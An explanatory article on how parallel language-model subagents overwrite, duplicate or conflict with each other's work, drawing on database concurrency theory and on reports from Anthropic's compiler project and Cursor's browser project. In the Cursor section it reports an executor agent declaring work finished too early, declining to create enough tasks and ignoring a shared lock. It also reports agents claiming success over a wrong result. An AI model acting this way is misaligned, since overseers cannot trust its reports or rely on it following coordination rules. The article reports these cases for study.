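# Conflicting actions and duplicated work among parallel language-model subagents

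## What parallel subagents are and how they get in each other's way

Parallel subagents are language-model agents that work at the same time on different parts of one job. Engineers usually use "agent" to mean a language model that uses tools in a loop. It reads its instructions, calls a tool such as a web search or a file editor, and uses the result to choose the next call, until it stops. One agent, the orchestrator, splits the job into parts, starts subagents to work on them, and combines the results. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* recommends this arrangement when the parts of a job can't be listed in advance, as with a code change that may touch any number of files.

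A model on its own only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, runs the tool calls, returns the results to the model, and starts and connects agents. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for programming work. Many conditions for a collision depend on the harness: whether two agents edit in the same folder, how many agents can run at once, and whether one agent can save over a newer version of a file.

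People use subagents partly for speed and partly to save space in the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. Everything an agent reads takes up space there. OpenAI's *Subagents* warns that test logs, search output and exploration notes can bury the requirements and decisions in a long conversation, even when the window is large. A subagent reads this material in its own window and returns a short result.

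### What a subagent can see

Because its context window is separate, a new subagent in Claude Code does not see the user's conversation with the orchestrator or the files the orchestrator has already read, according to Anthropic's documentation. It works from its own standing instructions and a delegation message, in which the orchestrator describes the task. Most subagents also get the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the repository's state, which the harness takes when the subagent starts. The subagent has to find anything else by reading. The orchestrator receives only the subagent's final result, not the tool calls that led to it.

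A "fork" is a subagent that inherits the whole conversation up to the moment it starts, and some harnesses let subagents send each other messages. But like any other subagent, a fork can't see what the orchestrator and the other subagents do after it starts, unless it learns of it from a message or a shared file.

A requirement that the user stated an hour ago reaches a subagent only if the orchestrator repeats it or a project file contains it. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026), an engineer's account of his own Claude Code sessions, describes a mild case. Garg had loaded coding guidance into the main session and assumed that the subagents would follow it too, but the orchestrator had not passed it on. Course slides from the University of Texas at Austin treat the delegation message as a contract with four fields: objective, output, tools and boundaries. A task boundary states what one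 agent may change or investigate and what it must leave to the others.

### The parts of git that matter here

Most coding agents work in repositories managed with Git, a program that records successive versions of a folder of files. A commit is one recorded version, together with a link to the version before it. A branch is a named line of commits, which grows as people or agents commit to it. A worktree is an editable copy of the files. One repository can have several worktrees. According to the Git manual, they share the recorded history, but each keeps its own files and its own record of which branch it is on. By default, Git allows a branch to be open in only one worktree at a time.

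To merge two branches, git compares each branch's current version of a file with the original from which both branches started, then combines the changes. If only one branch changed an area of the file, git keeps that change. If both changed the same area, there is a textual conflict, and git leaves both versions in the file, between markers, for a person or an agent to resolve. Git compares only lines of text and does not run the program to check whether the merged version works.

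### Overwritten edits

The simplest collision needs only one file and two agents. Suppose that two subagents, A and B, share a folder with this settings file in it:

```
timeout = 30
region = eu
cache = on
log = info
```

The orchestrator has assigned A to raise the timeout to 60 and B to add a retry count. B's tool saves whole files, and the harness does not check whether a file has changed since the agent read it.

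| Step | Action | Shared file afterwards |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | A reads the file | timeout 30, no retry count |
| 2 | B reads the file | timeout 30, no retry count |
| 3 | A changes the timeout and saves | timeout 60, no retry count |
| 4 | B adds `retries = 3` to the copy it read in step 2 and saves the whole file | timeout 30, retry count 3 |

A's change is gone because B edited an older copy of the file and wrote it over A's version. This is called a lost update. Neither tool call produced an error, so A reports that it raised the timeout and B reports that it added the retry count. Both reports accurately describe what the agents did, so an orchestrator that reads only the reports has no reason to check the file again. Tests may also miss the lost change, since a program with a 30-second timeout usually still runs.

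If B had saved before A read the file, A would have started from a version that included the retry count, and both changes would have survived. The same two instructions can therefore succeed on one run and fail on the next, depending on which agent is faster.

The outcome also depends on the editing tool. Claude Code has a Write tool, which replaces a file's full content, and an Edit tool, which Anthropic describes as replacing one exact string with another. If B had used Edit to put the new line after `log = info`, the harness would have matched that string against the current file, and A's timeout would have stayed at 60. If B had instead tried to replace `timeout = 30` with the same line plus the retry count, the match would have failed because A had changed the value to 60, and B would have had to read the file again. Exact-string edits prevent many lost updates, but an agent can also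 rewrite a file through a shell command without this check.

Some commands affect many files at once. In the session Garg describes, one of four subagents ran `git stash`, which sets aside uncommitted changes, and then `git stash pop`, which restores them, while other subagents were writing in the same working copy. Nothing broke that time. The command is harmless when one agent works alone, but when several share a working copy, it can also stash the others' unfinished edits.

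In a second version of the example, each agent has its own worktree, and both start from the commit in which the timeout is 30. A changes the timeout to 60 and commits. B adds the retry count, again saves the whole file, and commits a version in which the timeout is still 30. When the orchestrator merges the two branches, git compares each version with the original. A's branch changed the first line, and B's branch only added a line at the end, so the merged file has a timeout of 60 and a retry count of 3. B's old timeout doesn't replace A's because git merges only the lines that each branch changed, whereas the plain save in step 4 kept B's old timeout.

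If B had put the retry count directly beneath the timeout, the two changes would have been on adjacent lines, and git would have reported a textual conflict. Somebody would have had to spend time resolving it, but neither change would have disappeared unnoticed. This protection depends on merging the two versions. An orchestrator that copies B's finished file over A's still loses A's change.

Worktrees isolate files but little else, so two agents in separate worktrees can still use the same test database or network port. An agent can also start from the wrong version of the code. According to Anthropic, Claude Code by default creates a worktree from the main branch on the remote server, so the subagent's copy lacks the orchestrator's unpushed commits unless the user changes a setting. Some systems do not use worktrees to isolate agents, including Claude Code's agent teams, an experimental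 feature in which a lead session directs other sessions. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* warns that two team members who edit the same file will overwrite each other's work, and advises giving each member a different set of files.

### Duplicated work

Agents that never write to the same file can still duplicate each other's work. Suppose an orchestrator asks one subagent why computer chips became expensive in a given year and another what supply problems chipmakers had that year. Both questions lead to the same searches and articles, even though they are worded differently. Neither subagent can see the other's searches, so both do the reading and the user pays for it twice. The orchestrator may also receive one article's claim in two reports and mistake it for two independent findings.

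In code, two subagents may each write a function that formats dates, under different names in different files. Git merges both without reporting a conflict, and the project now has two functions to maintain.

Subagents often duplicate only part of each other's work. Two of Garg's four subagents had different tasks in different files, but both tasks concerned the same part of the program, so each agent had to learn the same architecture and testing conventions before it could begin. He concluded that tasks which need the same understanding should usually go to the same agent. That saves reading but gives up some parallelism, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how much of each task consists of learning the code.

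Subagents can also repeat work on purpose. *Building effective agents* describes two ways of running models in parallel. "Sectioning" divides a job into independent parts, and "voting" gives the same task to several models to get different attempts. Several reviewers may search the same code for security holes because each can miss what another finds. Anthropic's guide to agent teams likewise suggests having several agents investigate rival explanations of one bug and try to disprove each other's. The slides from UT Austin point out that a reviewer with a fresh context window has the further advantage that it did not choose the design, so it can criticise the design without contradicting its own earlier work.

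A second attempt at a task is a check if the orchestrator asked for it and compares the two results, because the comparison gives information about whether the first is right. If two agents happened to work on the same question and the orchestrator merely joins their reports together, the second attempt is duplicated work and adds almost nothing. A count of repeated searches or file reads therefore cannot measure waste without some record of what the orchestrator intended.

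### Excess spawning

Excess spawning means starting more subagents than the job can use. Suppose a user asks which version of a library a project depends on. One file contains the answer, but the orchestrator starts six subagents, and five of them search where the answer cannot be. All six use tokens, the units of text that providers usually charge for, and the orchestrator has to read six reports.

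The number of agents a job can use at once depends on which parts have to wait for others. UT Austin's *Parallel subagents*, another set of course slides, gives an example with six parts. The interface has to come first. The parser, the documentation and the benchmarks can then proceed together, the integration tests have to wait for all three, and the release comes last. The job therefore never has work for more than three agents at once. An agent assigned to the integration tests too early must either wait or guess what the parser will look like.

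A harness can limit the number of subagents, but the same limit doesn't suit every task. By default, Claude Code won't start another subagent while 20 are running, but Anthropic sets no limit on the total over a session, and subagents can start other subagents, up to three layers deep. Twenty may be too few for a job with hundreds of unrelated files and is far too many for the library question. Running more subagents than a task needs also makes the other failures more likely, because the number of pairs that can collide grows faster than the number of agents, from 6 pairs with four agents to 190 with twenty.

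### Incompatible plans

The last failure can occur even when every agent has stayed in its own files and done its own task well. Suppose one subagent writes the server side of a booking system and sends dates as a count of seconds, while another writes the web page and expects dates as text, such as "2026-12-05", because the delegation messages didn't specify a format. The branches merge cleanly, but the page displays the dates incorrectly. Two edits that merge cleanly but don't work together are called a semantic conflict, a problem human programmers knew well long before agents existed.

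*Parallel subagents* offers a test for whether two tasks are independent. Write R for the set of files a task reads and W for the set it writes. Tasks A and B are independent if

W_A ∩ (R_B ∪ W_B) = ∅ and W_B ∩ (R_A ∪ W_A) = ∅,

that is, if neither task writes anything that the other reads or writes. The two settings-file tasks fail the test, because both write the same file. So does a pair in which A rewrites an interface file and B only reads it: nothing gets overwritten, but B may build on a version that A is about to replace.

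The booking system passes the test because the server agent and the web agent never open each other's files. The date format they both depend on is in neither set of files because nobody has written it down. The slides mention this gap: agents that depend on a shared rule that is still changing are coupled even when their files differ. If the orchestrator settles the format first and puts it in a file that both agents read and neither may change, the dependence becomes visible. But the orchestrator has to notice that the format needs settling, and it may learn that only after work has started.

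### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Database researchers worked on lost updates for decades before language models existed. Their theory shows which orders of reads and writes lose a change and which rules, such as locks, prevent this. It doesn't estimate how often agents read and write in those orders, and it helps little when two agents research the same question.

Some people who built coding and research systems have reported what happened when they ran many agents on real jobs. Their reports can show that a failure occurs and describe the remedy they tried. But unless they also ran the same job without the remedy, a report cannot separate its effect from that of a better model or an easier task. Researchers can use public repositories to count how often agents' changes conflict and how often a clean merge fails afterwards. These repositories contain only submitted work,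 so they don't show edits that were lost inside a shared folder.

Researchers test whether a coordination mechanism helps by giving agents the same tasks with and without it. The mechanism might be messages, locks, a shared task record or explicit task boundaries. The most useful measure is joint success, the share of trials in which the combined work meets every agent's requirement. Having fewer conflicts is weaker evidence, because agents can avoid every conflict by leaving part of the job undone.

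## What database theory says about agents sharing files

Many programs read and change the same database records at once, although programmers write each one as if it would run alone. A transaction is a group of reads and writes that belong together, such as those that move money from one account to another. It either commits, which makes its changes permanent, or aborts, and the database discards them. For agents, the closest counterpart to a transaction is one subagent's whole task, from its first file read to its last save.

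### Serializability and the precedence graph

A parallel run is serializable if its result matches what the transactions would have produced running one at a time, in some order. Ports and Grittner (2012), in *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL*, explain that programmers want this property because if each transaction does the right thing alone, it will also do the right thing alongside any mix of the others, so nobody has to check the combinations.

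Comparing a run with every possible order would take too long, so databases look at pairs of operations. Two operations conflict if they belong to different transactions, concern the same item, and at least one of them is a write. Each conflict determines which transaction must come first:

- **Write-read:** B reads a value that A wrote, so A comes before B.
- **Write-write:** B replaces a value that A wrote, so A comes before B.
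- **Read-write, or antidependency:** A reads a value that B later replaces. A did not see B's change, so A comes before B.

A precedence graph has one point for each transaction and an arrow for each of these dependencies. If the arrows form a cycle, some transaction would have to come before itself, so no serial order has the same dependencies. If there is no cycle, any serial order that follows the arrows preserves them.

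In the settings-file example, where B saved an older copy of the file over A's change, B had read the version that A replaced, so B must come before A. But B also replaced A's version, so A must come before B. These two requirements form a cycle, and A's change was lost. If B had read the file after A saved it, every arrow would have pointed from A to B. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, reproduced the same kind of loss, a silent lost update, in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance.

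Serializability guarantees no more than a serial run would have achieved. The two agents that built the booking system never opened each other's files, so their graph has no arrows and their run counts as serializable, even though they used different date formats. The definition also accepts any serial order. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to peer agents with separate requests and explicitly excludes a parent's subagents. An orchestrator may need its subagents to work in a particular order, such as writing the parser before the integration tests, and has to enforce that order itself.

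### Three ways to prevent a lost update

**Two-phase locking** makes transactions wait. A transaction takes a read lock on an item before reading it and a write lock before changing it. Several transactions can hold read locks on the same item, but a write lock excludes all other locks. Once a transaction has released any lock, it may not take a new one. In the strict form, it keeps all its locks until it commits. If every transaction follows these rules, every run is serializable, a theorem that Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues (1995) restate in *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels*. With the settings file, the steps are:

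1. A and B each take a read lock and read the file.
2. A asks for a write lock and has to wait for B to release its read lock.
3. B asks for a write lock and has to wait for A. Neither can continue, which is a deadlock.
4. The lock manager detects the deadlock and aborts B, which releases B's lock.
5. A saves the timeout of 60 and commits.
6. B starts again, reads the new file, and adds the retry count.

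Both changes survive. If each agent had asked for a write lock at the start, B would have waited for A and the two would not have deadlocked. But an agent can do this only if it knows before reading a file that it will change the file.

**Optimistic concurrency control** lets transactions run without locks and checks them at the end. *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* (Kung and Robinson, 1981) divides a transaction into three phases. In the read phase, the transaction reads data and makes its changes on private copies. In the validation phase, the database checks whether another transaction has meanwhile changed anything that this one read. If none has, the database publishes the private copies in the write phase.

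With the settings file, A and B both read the original and edit private copies. A finishes first, passes validation, and publishes the timeout of 60. B then fails validation because A has changed a file that B read. The database discards B's copy, and B starts again from A's version. Neither agent waits, but B's first attempt is wasted. A transaction can also fail repeatedly, which is called starvation. Kung and Robinson propose letting a starving transaction run while nothing else can write to the database.

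**Snapshot isolation** gives each transaction a fixed view of the data as it stood when the transaction started. When a transaction tries to commit, the database checks only its writes and aborts it if another transaction has committed a change to any of the same items since the snapshot. In the settings file example, A commits first, B's commit fails because both changed the same file, and B tries again from a new snapshot.

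All three methods preserve A's timeout. They differ when agents read the same data but change different parts of it. Ports and Grittner give the example of two doctors, Alice and Bob, who are both on call. Two transactions each check that at least two doctors are on call, then one takes Alice off call and the other takes Bob off. Under snapshot isolation, both transactions count two doctors, and both commit because they changed different records. This leaves nobody on call, an anomaly called write skew. Running the transactions one after the other, in either order, would have left one doctor on call, because the second transaction would have counted only one and stopped. Two-phase locking prevents write skew because the read locks conflict with the writes, and optimistic concurrency control prevents it because the later transaction's reads are out of date.

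Subagents can duplicate code in the same way. With the two date-formatting functions, each subagent searches the project, finds no such function, and writes its own in a new file. In a serial run, the second subagent would have found the first one's function. Locks on existing files don't help, because the new files don't exist yet when the subagents search. Databases deal with this through predicate locks, which cover everything that matches a search condition, including items added later.

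Git worktrees resemble snapshot isolation because each agent reads from a fixed starting version and the merge compares only what the agents changed. Lyu and colleagues rate the protection lower, close to read committed, a database level that hides only other transactions' unfinished changes. Git doesn't record what an agent read, so it can't detect whether that information is out of date.

PostgreSQL keeps such a record. Every cycle that can occur under snapshot isolation contains two antidependencies in a row, so PostgreSQL checks for that pattern and aborts a transaction when it could lead to an anomaly. In benchmarks by Ports and Grittner, who worked on PostgreSQL, this method reduced performance by less than 7% compared with plain snapshot isolation.

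### A wrong result without overlapping writes

Lyu and colleagues recorded a run in which two agents kept their writes separate, as Anthropic advises for agent teams, and still produced a wrong result. The agents worked on a live cluster managed by Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. A Kubernetes deployment specifies which image, or packaged version of a program, to run and how many copies of it.

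A faulty rollout had put the wrong image on several deployments, and agent A had to find and repair them all. Agent B had to prepare a canary release, a trial deployment that would later receive a small share of user traffic, for a service called geo. B was to read geo's current image and create a deployment called geo-canary with the same image and no running copies yet.

| Time in seconds | Action | Images afterwards |
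| :- | :- | :- |
| before 4.5 | A lists the deployments and finds three with the wrong image, including geo | geo wrong, no canary |
| 4.5 | B reads geo's image | geo wrong, no canary |
| 6.1 | B creates geo-canary with the image it read | geo wrong, canary wrong |
| 8.2 | A repairs the three deployments it found | geo right, canary wrong |

Both agents reported success. If A had run first, B would have copied the repaired image. If B had run first, A's search would have found the canary as a fourth deployment to repair. Either way the canary would have the right image, so the actual result matches neither serial order. The precedence graph contains the same cycle as the doctors example. B must come before A because B read an image that A later replaced, and A must come before B because A searched the list before B added to it.

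In the two Kubernetes tasks, agent A changed only existing deployments and agent B only created a new one, so their writes never overlapped. Lyu and colleagues write, "Partitioning constrains writes; the bug is in reads." The tasks would fail the independence test in UT Austin's slides, which also compares each agent's writes with the other's reads. But to apply the test beforehand, an orchestrator would have to know that A would search every deployment and B would read geo.

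Lyu and colleagues argue that a stronger model would have acted no differently, because each step was correct when the agent took it. That seems too strong. A's closing check listed the new canary, but A decided it was outside the incident. A more careful agent might have compared the canary's image with the others. Still, a final check can't rule the problem out, because another agent may change something right after it.

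The run shows that real agents can produce this anomaly, but not how often they do. A's task came from AIOpsLab, a Microsoft benchmark of cloud-operations problems, and Lyu and colleagues wrote B's task to conflict with it.

### Why agents strain the classical methods

Lyu and colleagues ran the same pair of tasks under several forms of coordination. The agents took 50.2 seconds when they ran one after the other and 31.8 seconds when they ran at the same time without coordination, but the uncoordinated run left the wrong image on the canary.

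Two-phase locking gave the right result but took 53.1 seconds. Both agents had read widely at the start, so they held many read locks. B couldn't create the canary because A had locked the whole range it searched, and A couldn't repair geo because B had a read lock on it. The system detected the deadlock after about 16 seconds and aborted B, which had to redo all its work. Optimistic concurrency control also gave the right result but took 63.7 seconds. B had begun by listing everything in the cluster, so all three of A's repairs changed something B had read. B failed validation and lost about 32 seconds of work.

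These problems arise partly because an agent's transactions are long. A database transaction typically takes milliseconds, whereas an agent may spend minutes generating text. Suppose that others change the data a transaction has read at random times, on average once every ten minutes. A ten-millisecond transaction then has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of encountering such a change. The chance is 39% for an agent that works for five minutes and 86% for one that works for twenty. If every such change forced a restart, the twenty-minute agent would need more than seven attempts on average.

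Agents also read far more than they use. Kung and Robinson expected optimistic methods to work well where each transaction touches a tiny part of the data. In one of their examples, two insertions into a large database index conflict with a probability below 0.0007, since each reads only a few pages of the index. But an agent may search a whole repository before it changes one line. Many of the resulting conflicts are harmless, such as when an agent happens to open a log and another agent then adds a line to it, but a validation rule that compares only versions still rejects the work. The harness may also fail to record what an agent has read. Lyu and colleagues cite measurements of a system called S-Bus, in which the layer meant to record reads missed 74% of them on a set of coding tasks.

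Some actions can't be kept in a private copy until validation, as optimistic concurrency control requires. A change to a live Kubernetes cluster takes effect at once, and the agent needs to see that effect to continue. Two-phase locking may also be unable to undo such a change when it aborts an agent to break a deadlock. Khan describes a flight-booking agent that reads a travel date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting the reservation. Meanwhile the user changes the date to the 21st, and the agent books a ticket for the 14th, which a retry doesn't cancel. Ordinary code edits are easier to handle because a worktree can hold them until somebody decides to merge.

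Khan's measurements suggest that coordination need not be very expensive. Locking raised costs to at most 1.6 times those of uncoordinated runs with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5, both older models. Snapshot isolation with a check on reads increased token use by about 8% on one workload and had no clear effect on the others. Khan's transactions were short, though. An agent read some shared values, generated a response and wrote the result, so a retry repeated only that step, whereas a restart in the Kubernetes runs repeated the whole task.

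That would be a reason to divide an agent's task into many small transactions, except that a value the agent read in an earlier transaction stays in its context window. The agent will go on using that value even if the file has changed since, and a database that validates only the latest transaction would not detect the problem.

### The case for adapting the methods

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that many failures which developers blame on poor communication between agents are concurrency problems. They want builders of multi-agent systems to adapt the database methods to agents instead of copying them. For example, a shared codebase may need full serializability, while agents that debate a question can manage with weaker isolation. A failed write should return an explanation of what changed and who changed it, so the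 agent can revise its plan. Harnesses could also interrupt an agent as soon as its reads are out of date, and save the model's internal state at checkpoints so a retry doesn't have to start over.

They answer four objections. Better models won't solve the problem, they argue, because with enough agents a conflict becomes almost certain, however good the model is. They argue against simply using existing database transactions because of the cost of inference and agents' unpredictable output. Some researchers favour data structures that let all copies converge automatically, but the copies can agree on a state that breaks a rule the application depends on. They consider tools such as branches and automated tests useful, but say these don't yet give agents clear rules for isolation, validation and undoing work.

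The reply about better models is only partly convincing. More agents make conflicts more likely, but a capable agent may notice a conflict and repair the damage. CoAgent's own protocol depends on this ability, since it notifies agents of relevant changes and lets them decide what to redo.

The paper's leading example also shows that an incomplete task is easy to mistake for a concurrency problem. Agent A reads `utils.py` and writes a program that calls the function `f_A` in it, while agent B renames that function, which breaks A's call. If B never looks for callers, the call would break even if A finished before B started. The parallel run then matches a serial order, and two-phase locking would only have delayed B's rename. The failure violates serializability only if B searched for callers before A saved its program.

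For the same reason, it is hard to tell how many failures the argument covers. Yang and colleagues cite a taxonomy in which 36.9% of failures are "inter-agent misalignment", and they trace these to stale reads and inconsistent state. Khan had already distinguished the failures in such taxonomies, which include repeated steps and mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its actions, from concurrency failures. Khan argues that concurrency failures are largely missing from the taxonomies because current benchmarks seldom make agents compete for shared state. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they discuss the trade-offs only qualitatively and leave tests on real workloads to others.

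Later papers question how far database guarantees reach, though not in direct reply to the earlier ones. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) points out that a database can detect that a fact has changed without determining whether the change invalidates an agent's reasoning. He and Yu (2026), in *When AI Agents Commit*, consider premises that lie outside the database. In their example, a purchasing agent relies on a supplier's certificate, which the issuer revokes while the agent is working. The file doesn't change, so a check for changed content misses the revocation. Both papers call for the system to record what a decision depends on, which includes more than the files the agent opened.

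### How often agents choose the same task

Two reads never conflict, so serializability doesn't measure duplicated research, which needs a different model. If two research subagents read the same twenty articles and write separate reports, their precedence graph has no arrows and the run is serializable, even though half the reading was unnecessary.

Suppose that N agents each pick one of M tasks at random, without seeing what the others pick. One agent misses a given task with probability 1 − 1/M, and all N agents miss it with probability (1 − 1/M)^N. The expected number of tasks that at least one agent picks is therefore M(1 − (1 − 1/M)^N). All other picks are redundant, and their expected number is

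N − M(1 − (1 − 1/M)^N).

For two agents this comes to 1/M, which agrees with Kung and Robinson's estimate that two processes, each using one of n equally likely items, need a lock only about once in n transactions. For 16 agents, the expected number of redundant picks is about 1.1 with 100 tasks, 5.7 with 16 tasks, and 15 with a single task. Even with as many tasks as agents, then, about a third of the agents repeat another agent's choice. The single-task case resembles what happened when Anthropic had 16 agents work on a compiler meant to build the Linux kernel.

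The model is only illustrative, since agents don't choose at random and an orchestrator often assigns the tasks. Assuming random choice may also underestimate redundant picks, because copies of one language model with the same instructions may prefer the same tasks, and any shared preference raises the expected number. If all 16 agents choose at random among the same ten of the 100 tasks, the expected number rises from 1.1 to 7.9. If they all take the task that looks most urgent, 15 picks are redundant, however long the list is.

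Agents can avoid these repeats by marking a task as taken before they start on it. But the task list is then a shared file too, so two agents can both read that a task is open and both claim it, unless the harness checks that the task is open and records the claim in a single step.

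## Reports from coding systems that ran many agents at once

The most detailed accounts of many agents working on one codebase come from Anthropic, Cursor and Cognition, which sell coding agents or the models inside them. Each has described what it tried and what went wrong. None ran a controlled comparison in which only the coordination changed, and all had a commercial reason to publicise successful runs. Their reports of failures need less caution, because a single log is enough to establish, for example, that an agent failed to release a lock.

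### Claim files in a shared git repository

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how he had 16 agents write a C compiler. The hardest goal was to compile the Linux kernel. The agents wrote 100,000 lines of Rust over two weeks and nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. Their compiler can build a kernel that boots on three processor families, although on x86 GCC has to compile one early boot stage.

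Carlini used no orchestrator. Each agent worked in its own container, an isolated environment with its own clone of a shared repository, and the agents could not message each other. Carlini prompted every agent to break the problem into small pieces and decide what to do next. Agents usually took what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. When a session ended, the harness started a new one in a fresh container.

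To keep the agents from all choosing the same problem, Carlini had each one claim a task by adding a text file to a folder called `current_tasks`. Suppose that agents A and B both want to write the code that parses `if` statements. Given how git handles pushes, the claim works like this:

1. A and B each look in the folder and find no claim on the task.
2. Each adds `parse_if_statement.txt` to its own clone and commits it.
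3. A pushes its commit to the shared repository, which accepts it.
4. B tries to push, and git rejects the push because the shared branch now has a commit that B's clone lacks.
5. B pulls A's commit, finds the claim, and chooses another task.
6. A finishes, merges what other agents have pushed in the meantime, pushes its own work, and deletes the claim file.

In step 4, git checks for newer changes and records the claim in a single operation, which is what a shared task list needs. The check applies to the whole branch, so git would have rejected B's first push even if A had claimed a different task. In that case, B could have merged A's commit and pushed again within seconds. B has to look in the folder again after pulling, because git merges two identical new files without reporting a conflict.

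A claim reserves a task but not the files the task will change. Carlini writes that merge conflicts were frequent and that Claude was able to resolve them. He doesn't count them or say whether an agent ever dropped another's change while resolving one.

### When every agent fixed the same bug

Early in the project, the test suites contained many failing tests, so each agent could easily pick a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program, such as SQLite or Redis.

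The kernel was a single large task. Every agent tried to build it, hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the other agents' changes. Carlini found that running 16 agents didn't help at this stage. Since each agent had its own clone, they probably overwrote each other's changes when they merged. Two different fixes for one bug usually change the same lines, so git reports a textual conflict, and the agent that merges second can keep its own version and discard the other.

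Carlini doesn't explain why the claim files failed to prevent this. Git can't stop an agent from working on a task it hasn't claimed, or from claiming the same bug under a different file name. Even if one agent had claimed the bug and the other 15 had respected the claim, the kernel stage would have used fewer tokens but gone no faster, because those 15 would have had nothing to do.

Carlini instead changed the test so that different agents would find different bugs. His harness compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC, which he could trust, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the agents' compiler had handled its share of the files correctly. If the kernel failed, the harness could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow down the location of the fault.

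Suppose, as an invented example, that the agents' new compiler gets 40 kernel files wrong. If every agent compiles the whole kernel with it, they all run into the same first failure. If each agent instead uses it on a random 5% of the files, each gets about two of the 40 faulty files, and any two agents have only about a one in ten chance of sharing one, so they can mostly work on different failures. In the actual project, some bugs appeared only when two particular files were both compiled with the new compiler, and the agents had to run a separate search for those pairs.

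The method requires a second compiler that already works, which few projects have. Carlini also used random selection in the ordinary tests. A fast mode ran 1% or 10% of them, with a different sample for each agent, so the agents together still covered all the files. Each agent's sample stayed the same from run to run, so the agent could notice when a change broke something.

Working on separate tasks didn't stop the agents from duplicating code. Carlini notes that code written by language models often reimplements existing functions, and he assigned one agent to find and merge the duplicates. Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added automatic tests on new commits and stricter rules against breaking existing code. Some of those breakages may have been semantic conflicts between agents, but a single agent working on 100,000 lines can also break old features,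 and Carlini doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

### Cursor's shared file and its lock

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, ran a larger project. Wilson Lin describes it in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) and, in more detail, in *Towards self-driving codebases* (February 2026). The agents had to build a web browser from scratch, and in close to a week they wrote over a million lines of code in about 1,000 files. Lin did not intend the browser for outside use and expected its code to have flaws.

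In the first multi-agent design, all agents had the same role and coordinated through one shared file. Each agent read the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task, and updated its status. A lock was supposed to let only one agent change the file at a time.

Agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it. Some stopped working while they held it, some tried to take a lock they already had, and some changed the file without taking the lock. More prompting didn't help. With 20 agents running, throughput fell to that of one to three agents, and Lin writes that the agents spent most of their time waiting. He gave them a tool to explicitly wait for another agent to finish, but they rarely used it.

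These figures allow a rough estimate of how long the agents held the lock. Suppose that an agent holds it for a time h during each task and works without it for a time w. One agent alone finishes a task every h + w. A group of any size can finish at most one task every h, because only one agent can hold the lock at once. The group's throughput is therefore at most

(h + w) / h

times that of a single agent. If the lock was the bottleneck and this ratio was three, each agent held the lock for a third of its working time. If the ratio was one, it held the lock all the time. Changing one line in a status file takes seconds, so the agents must have kept the lock while doing other work.

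Cursor then replaced the lock with optimistic concurrency control, which rejected an agent's write if the file had changed since the agent read it. Lin found this simpler and more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. No agent took responsibility for a complete feature, and the agents could work for long periods without making progress.

Lin attributes the agents' avoidance of hard tasks to the lack of hierarchy. Optimistic concurrency control may have contributed, since a short task leaves less time for another agent to make a conflicting change. But the agents avoided hard tasks under the lock too, and Lin doesn't measure how much either cause mattered.

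### From one executor to recursive planners

Cursor next gave the agents different roles. A planner wrote out the approach, an executor was responsible for carrying it out and gave tasks to workers, and a judge decided after each round whether to run another. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round took as long as its slowest worker. The planner had also made all its decisions at the start, so agents continued in bad directions until the next round.

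The following version removed the planner and let the executor plan continuously while workers ran, which gave the executor too much to do. It slept at random times, stopped running agents, did work itself, failed to merge workers' changes properly, and declared the job finished too early. It also refused to create more than a few narrow tasks. Lin found that agents told to generate "many" tasks tended to generate few, while agents given a range of 20 to 100 produced much more ambitious plans. He doesn't say how many of the extra tasks were useful.

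In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project but writes no code. When part of the project is large enough, the planner starts a subplanner to take over that part, and subplanners can start more subplanners. Workers complete single tasks in their own copies of the repository and don't communicate with each other. When a worker finishes, it writes a report on its change, findings and concerns for the planner that requested the task.

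This arrangement reduces collisions because planners hand out work from different parts of the project. Collisions can still happen when two parts depend on the same file. For a while, Cursor had an integrator, an agent that checked and merged all work. Hundreds of workers had to wait for it, so Lin removed it and the workers resolved merge conflicts themselves.

Cursor also dropped the rule that every commit had to be fully correct. Under that rule, one typo or changed function could stop the whole system. Workers left their own tasks to fix the error, and they interfered with each other because, as in Carlini's kernel stage, many agents were working on the same error at once.

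The system's speed helps to explain why the rule slowed work so much. At its peak, the system made about 1,000 commits an hour. If a worker needs five minutes to build and test its change, other agents make about 83 commits at that rate before it finishes, so the version it tested is out of date. To guarantee that every commit works, the system would have to test again after each merge while the other agents wait.

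Lin therefore accepted a small, steady number of errors and left later agents to fix them. He suggests keeping a separate release branch, where an agent regularly takes a snapshot and repairs it. Cursor also lets agents occasionally edit the same file or refactor the same code, because using extra tokens seemed preferable to building a more complicated system. These choices may be reasonable for an experimental browser, but in a payment system even a short-lived error could do lasting damage. Lin describes the error rate as stable and the conflicts as minimal but gives no figures for either.

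### Why claims worked for Carlini but locks failed for Cursor

Neither Carlini nor Lin compares the two systems, so any explanation of the difference is an inference. The most likely one is that a claim in Carlini's system blocked one task, while Cursor's lock blocked a file that every agent needed.

| | Carlini's claim files | Cursor's lock |
| :- | :- | :- |
| What a claim blocks | One task | The coordination file |
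| What happens when two agents claim at once | Git rejects the second push | Depends on the agents using the lock correctly |
| Effect of holding a claim for hours | Other agents choose other tasks | Other agents wait |
| Effect of never releasing it | One task stays unavailable | Nobody can properly claim or update a task |

Carlini's agents could make the same mistakes as Cursor's with less disruption. One of them ran a command that killed its own loop. If it held a claim on a task at the time, the other agents lost access to that task but could continue with the rest.

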